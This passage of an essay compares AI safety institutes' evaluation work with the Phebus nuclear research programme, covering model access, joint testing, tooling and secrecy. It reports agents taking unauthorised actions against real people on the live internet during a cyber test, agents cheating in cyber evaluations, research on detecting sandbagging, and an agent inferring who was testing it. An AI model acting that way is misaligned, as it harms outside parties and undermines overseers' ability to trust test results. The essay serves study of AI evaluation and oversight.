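Partners joined Phebus because it offered an experiment they could not run themselves, and IRSN could ask for money or work in return. An AI institute also needs a facility, usually an isolated set of computers on which a model can use tools or attack a simulated network, but much of that facility is software that other institutes can copy. The model is harder to get because a company owns it. An AI institute therefore depends on the company for access, as Phebus partners depended on IRSN, but it has less to offer in exchange than they did.

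Access depends mainly on voluntary agreements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the two companies agreed in August 2024 to let the US institute test their models before and after release, but that the agreements were not legally binding. The UK government has similar agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. The AI Security Institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared access to data and joint publications.

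This access also depended on a foreign government. In September 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US authorities considered the models secure. It reversed this in October, after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. When a reporter asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan replied that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

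The Phebus partners had a firmer arrangement, because their contributions entitled them to the results. NIST runs a partly similar consortium for AI, which more than 280 organisations had joined by 2026. Members contribute expertise, products, data or models (MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026)). But the consortium develops guidelines and ways of measuring AI, and membership does not oblige a company to submit its next model for testing.

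Institutes could still use the Phebus arrangement among themselves. An institute with little money could write a set of test tasks in its own language, or lend two engineers, and receive the full results of a joint test in return. To get access to companies' models, institutes can offer skilled testing and, as CEPA points out, national security information that the companies lack. A legal right to access would be more dependable than either offer.

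Relying on AI companies for access to models also affects an institute's independence. A company can withdraw its models if it dislikes an institute's findings, whereas EDF, which helped pay for Phebus, could not take the reactor away. There is no public evidence that a company has done this, but the possibility alone could make an institute more cautious. Giving several institutes access to the same model would offer some protection, as sharing the data with foreign regulators did in Phebus.

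### When the test facility leaks

Phebus was also a hazardous facility, and the safety authorities had to approve each new kind of experiment. Tests at AI institutes can be hazardous too. On 28 July 2026 the British institute gave AI agents, models that plan and act on their own, a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

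The institute disclosed the incident and described its security changes and remaining work on 1 October. The Phebus experience suggests that someone outside the test team should also approve the environment before a dangerous test. The experience supports sharing a few well-protected environments among institutes. If the institute with the most staff had trouble containing its agents, ten institutes each building their own environment would probably have more trouble in total.

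### Joint tests and the Interpretation Circles

The joint testing exercises of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are its nearest equivalent to the Interpretation Circles, the voluntary groups that predicted and explained the Phebus results. The first two exercises took place in San Francisco in November 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The third was about agents, and the network published its results in July 2025 in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025).

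The third exercise had two parts. Singapore led the tests on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. Participants tested both open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones, using tasks from public benchmarks. They mainly aimed to improve testing methods. The published list of participants includes nine members of the network but not the United States.

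In the tests on sensitive information, agents had difficulty handling private data properly even when nobody was trying to trick them. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, such failures may occur because an agent does not understand how sensitive the data are or who will read the answer, or because it makes things up. Scores could also vary because automated and human graders sometimes disagreed about what a task required. The institute then ran a further exercise with more realistic tasks to explore these problems.

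Researchers followed a similar sequence after Phebus, when they built smaller experiments to explain results from the large ones. The disagreement between graders has no real counterpart in Phebus. Analysts there argued about the accuracy of their measurements, but they did not have to decide what counted as a gram of caesium.

The network could also easily adopt the circles' practice of submitting predictions before each test. Institutes could record the scores they expect from a new model and afterwards explain any errors in their predictions. This would take a few hours of work and would show whether testers understand the models as well as they think they do.

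### One model tested by two institutes

In July 2026 the UK institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, and the institutes published their results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In one test, the testers gave Kimi K3 initial access to a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts (TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). In another, it faced 41 tasks that required exploiting software flaws. Leading American models achieved a full exploit in 20 of them and Kimi K3 in none (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

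The two tests complement each other much as integral and separate-effect tests do in reactor research. The attack on the whole network showed that Kimi K3 could sometimes break into a network by itself, at least where the defences were weak and nobody was responding to the attack. Someone who saw only the results of the 41 tasks might have concluded that it could not.

However, one success in ten attempts is too little evidence to estimate the success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.3 to 45 per cent.

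A joint assessment is also a weaker check than a standard problem such as ISP-46, in which 33 organizations separately calculated the same Phebus test. When two institutes work as one team, their agreement is little evidence that another team would get the same answer. Testers' results can differ widely. The AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on the computing power an agent may use changes its measured ability and how fast AI appears to be advancing. The tester chooses that limit, just as the analyst chose the fuel's collapse temperature in ISP-46.

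Institutes could copy the standard problem more closely. Each would test the same version of a model twice, once with its usual settings and once with shared settings, and submit its results before seeing anyone else's. Differences that disappeared in the second round would come from the institutes' choice of settings. SARNET partners separated the effects of users and models in a similar way when they simulated an accident in a German containment.

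ISP-46 also had measurements to check the calculations against, whereas nobody knows the true ability of a new model. Researchers can sometimes get round this by training a model to behave in a known way. The British institute has used an "auditing game" to assess ten methods of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test. In the game, one team trains some models to sandbag and another tries to identify them. A method that fails in the game deserves little trust on a real model, but one that succeeds could still miss sandbagging that nobody trained into the model on purpose.

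### Inspect and ASTEC

The accident code ASTEC gave SARNET's partners a common tool. Inspect, which the British institute released as open-source software in April 2024, does something similar for AI testers. They use it to set tasks, give a model tools, hold multi-turn conversations with it and have another model grade its answers. The institute has since added a library of ready-made tests, software for running agents in isolation and a tool for searching records of what the agents did. In June 2026 it published an "Engineering Playbook", which includes more of the software it uses for its own tests.

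Common software lets one institute repeat another's test without rebuilding it. It could also reduce the problem CEPA warns of, in which every government develops its own standards and companies face a patchwork of overlapping tests.

ASTEC stores knowledge as equations based on past measurements, so it can calculate an accident that has never happened. Inspect stores tasks and scoring rules and uses them to test an AI model that already exists, which makes it more like the instruments at Cadarache than like an accident code. No program predicts how an AI model would behave in situations nobody has tested, and researchers do not yet know enough to write one.

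SARNET's partners had to wait for ASTEC's developers to release new versions of the code. Inspect is open software, so an institute that needs a new feature can write it and share it. But if many institutes use the same grading tool, they will share its errors, so the most important results need a second check with different software.

### Choosing what to study

SARNET gave priority to research on phenomena that experts had rated as both important and poorly understood. The AI network has so far published open questions without ranking them this way. Around the time of the Seoul meeting, Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Canada's wrote about which information testers should share, and France's wrote about what to do first when resources are short.

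The French advice comes closest to SARNET's method. It recommends that testers first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then run a light test to see whether anything is worth a deeper study.

Several other efforts also set priorities, including the Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Research Priorities. Finlay (2026) writes in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that such efforts have largely proceeded in isolation. She proposes linking the network's work with the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

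Experts would find it harder to agree on a ranking for AI than they did for reactors. Reactor experts could consult risk studies. Hatz lists the lack of agreement about AI risks among the main limits of the nuclear comparison. The institutes could still score the risks separately and publish the spread of scores. A risk that half the experts consider grave and half consider negligible is a good candidate for research, but an average score would hide the disagreement.

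### Models that change within months

Analysing one Phebus test took about five years. The British institute published its results on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 around the start of May 2026, and by 28 September it was reporting on GPT-6 Astra. A five-year study of either would describe a model that few people still used. Companies can also withdraw a model, so researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment on it.

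Some of the work can outlast the models, just as the codes improved through Phebus remain in use although its reactor will never run again. For AI, what lasts is the methods for setting up a test, deciding how many times to run it and telling whether an agent cheated. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, a problem that is unlikely to disappear with the next model.

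Open-weight models make slower research possible because their developers cannot recall copies researchers have saved. The institute found in 2026 that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Researchers could therefore study an open model for a year or two and learn something about closed ones of similar ability. The results would not transfer completely, since closed models have different training and safeguards.

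An institute also has to protect slow research from urgent testing. At IRSN, nuclear safety staff did either research or expert assessment, while in radiation protection more people did both (IRSN, 2023). Separating the two roles looks safer for an AI institute, because a model about to be released will always seem more urgent than a two-year study.

### Scaling without physical laws

Analysts could use the small Phebus vessel to test codes for a full-size plant because particles settle according to the same laws in both. AI has no comparable laws connecting a model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour when millions of people use it.

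Even simple extrapolations depend on doubtful assumptions. If a model completes a network attack in one of ten attempts, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. But at the lower end of the confidence interval for Kimi K3, that chance is only about 5 per cent. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, whereas a real defender who noticed the first attack would try to block the next.

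The British institute reported in 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete by themselves had been doubling every few months. But the doubling had become faster over time, and recent models had exceeded the earlier trend. The trend therefore lacks the stable constants that an engineer would require of a law of settling.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In April 2026 the institute reported that an agent in an isolated environment had worked out the name of the organisation testing it, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. A model with that information might behave differently than it would in ordinary use, though the finding does not show that this agent did.

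Phebus results were also hard to scale up to a full-size reactor, especially for iodine, even though the underlying physics was settled. It helped to vary one condition at a time in smaller experiments. Institutes can do the same with AI by giving a model the same task with and without signs that it is being tested, or with a weak defender and then an active one. The British institute is already developing methods to study how a model's surroundings affect its behaviour. Such tests can identify which conditions matter, but they cannot provide a general formula for applying the results elsewhere, so institutes should limit their conclusions to conditions close to those they have tested.

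### Secrecy and rivalry

Phebus analysts could share nearly everything because measurements of caesium in a pipe don't help anyone build a weapon. But a test of whether a model can help with a biological attack contains dangerous details. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. The Canadian institute therefore recommends openly explaining a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive datasets and ways to get around safeguards.

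Nuclear researchers also worked with limits on sharing, and SARNET's partners decided who could see their data. AI institutes could use similar levels of access, with methods open to all, results open to members and the most dangerous material open only to named people. In a project supported by Google, the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) proposes common access levels for outside testers. Institutes also need not cooperate equally on every subject. *Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out four levels of cooperation between the UK institute and the EU AI Office, from full collaboration to deliberate separation.

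Rivalry between governments is harder to manage. CAISI (2026) said in a statement about the network that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. China has an institute but is outside the network, and its companies make some of the strongest open-weight models. Europe and China did work together on reactor safety, in the ALISA project on shared facilities. But a better understanding of molten fuel gives neither side much of an advantage, while a better test of cyberattacks also shows which attacks work.

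Rivals can most realistically cooperate on subjects such as how to report an incident, contain an agent during a test and calculate the uncertainty of a score. Institutes can exchange methods for these without handing over a model or the details of an attack.
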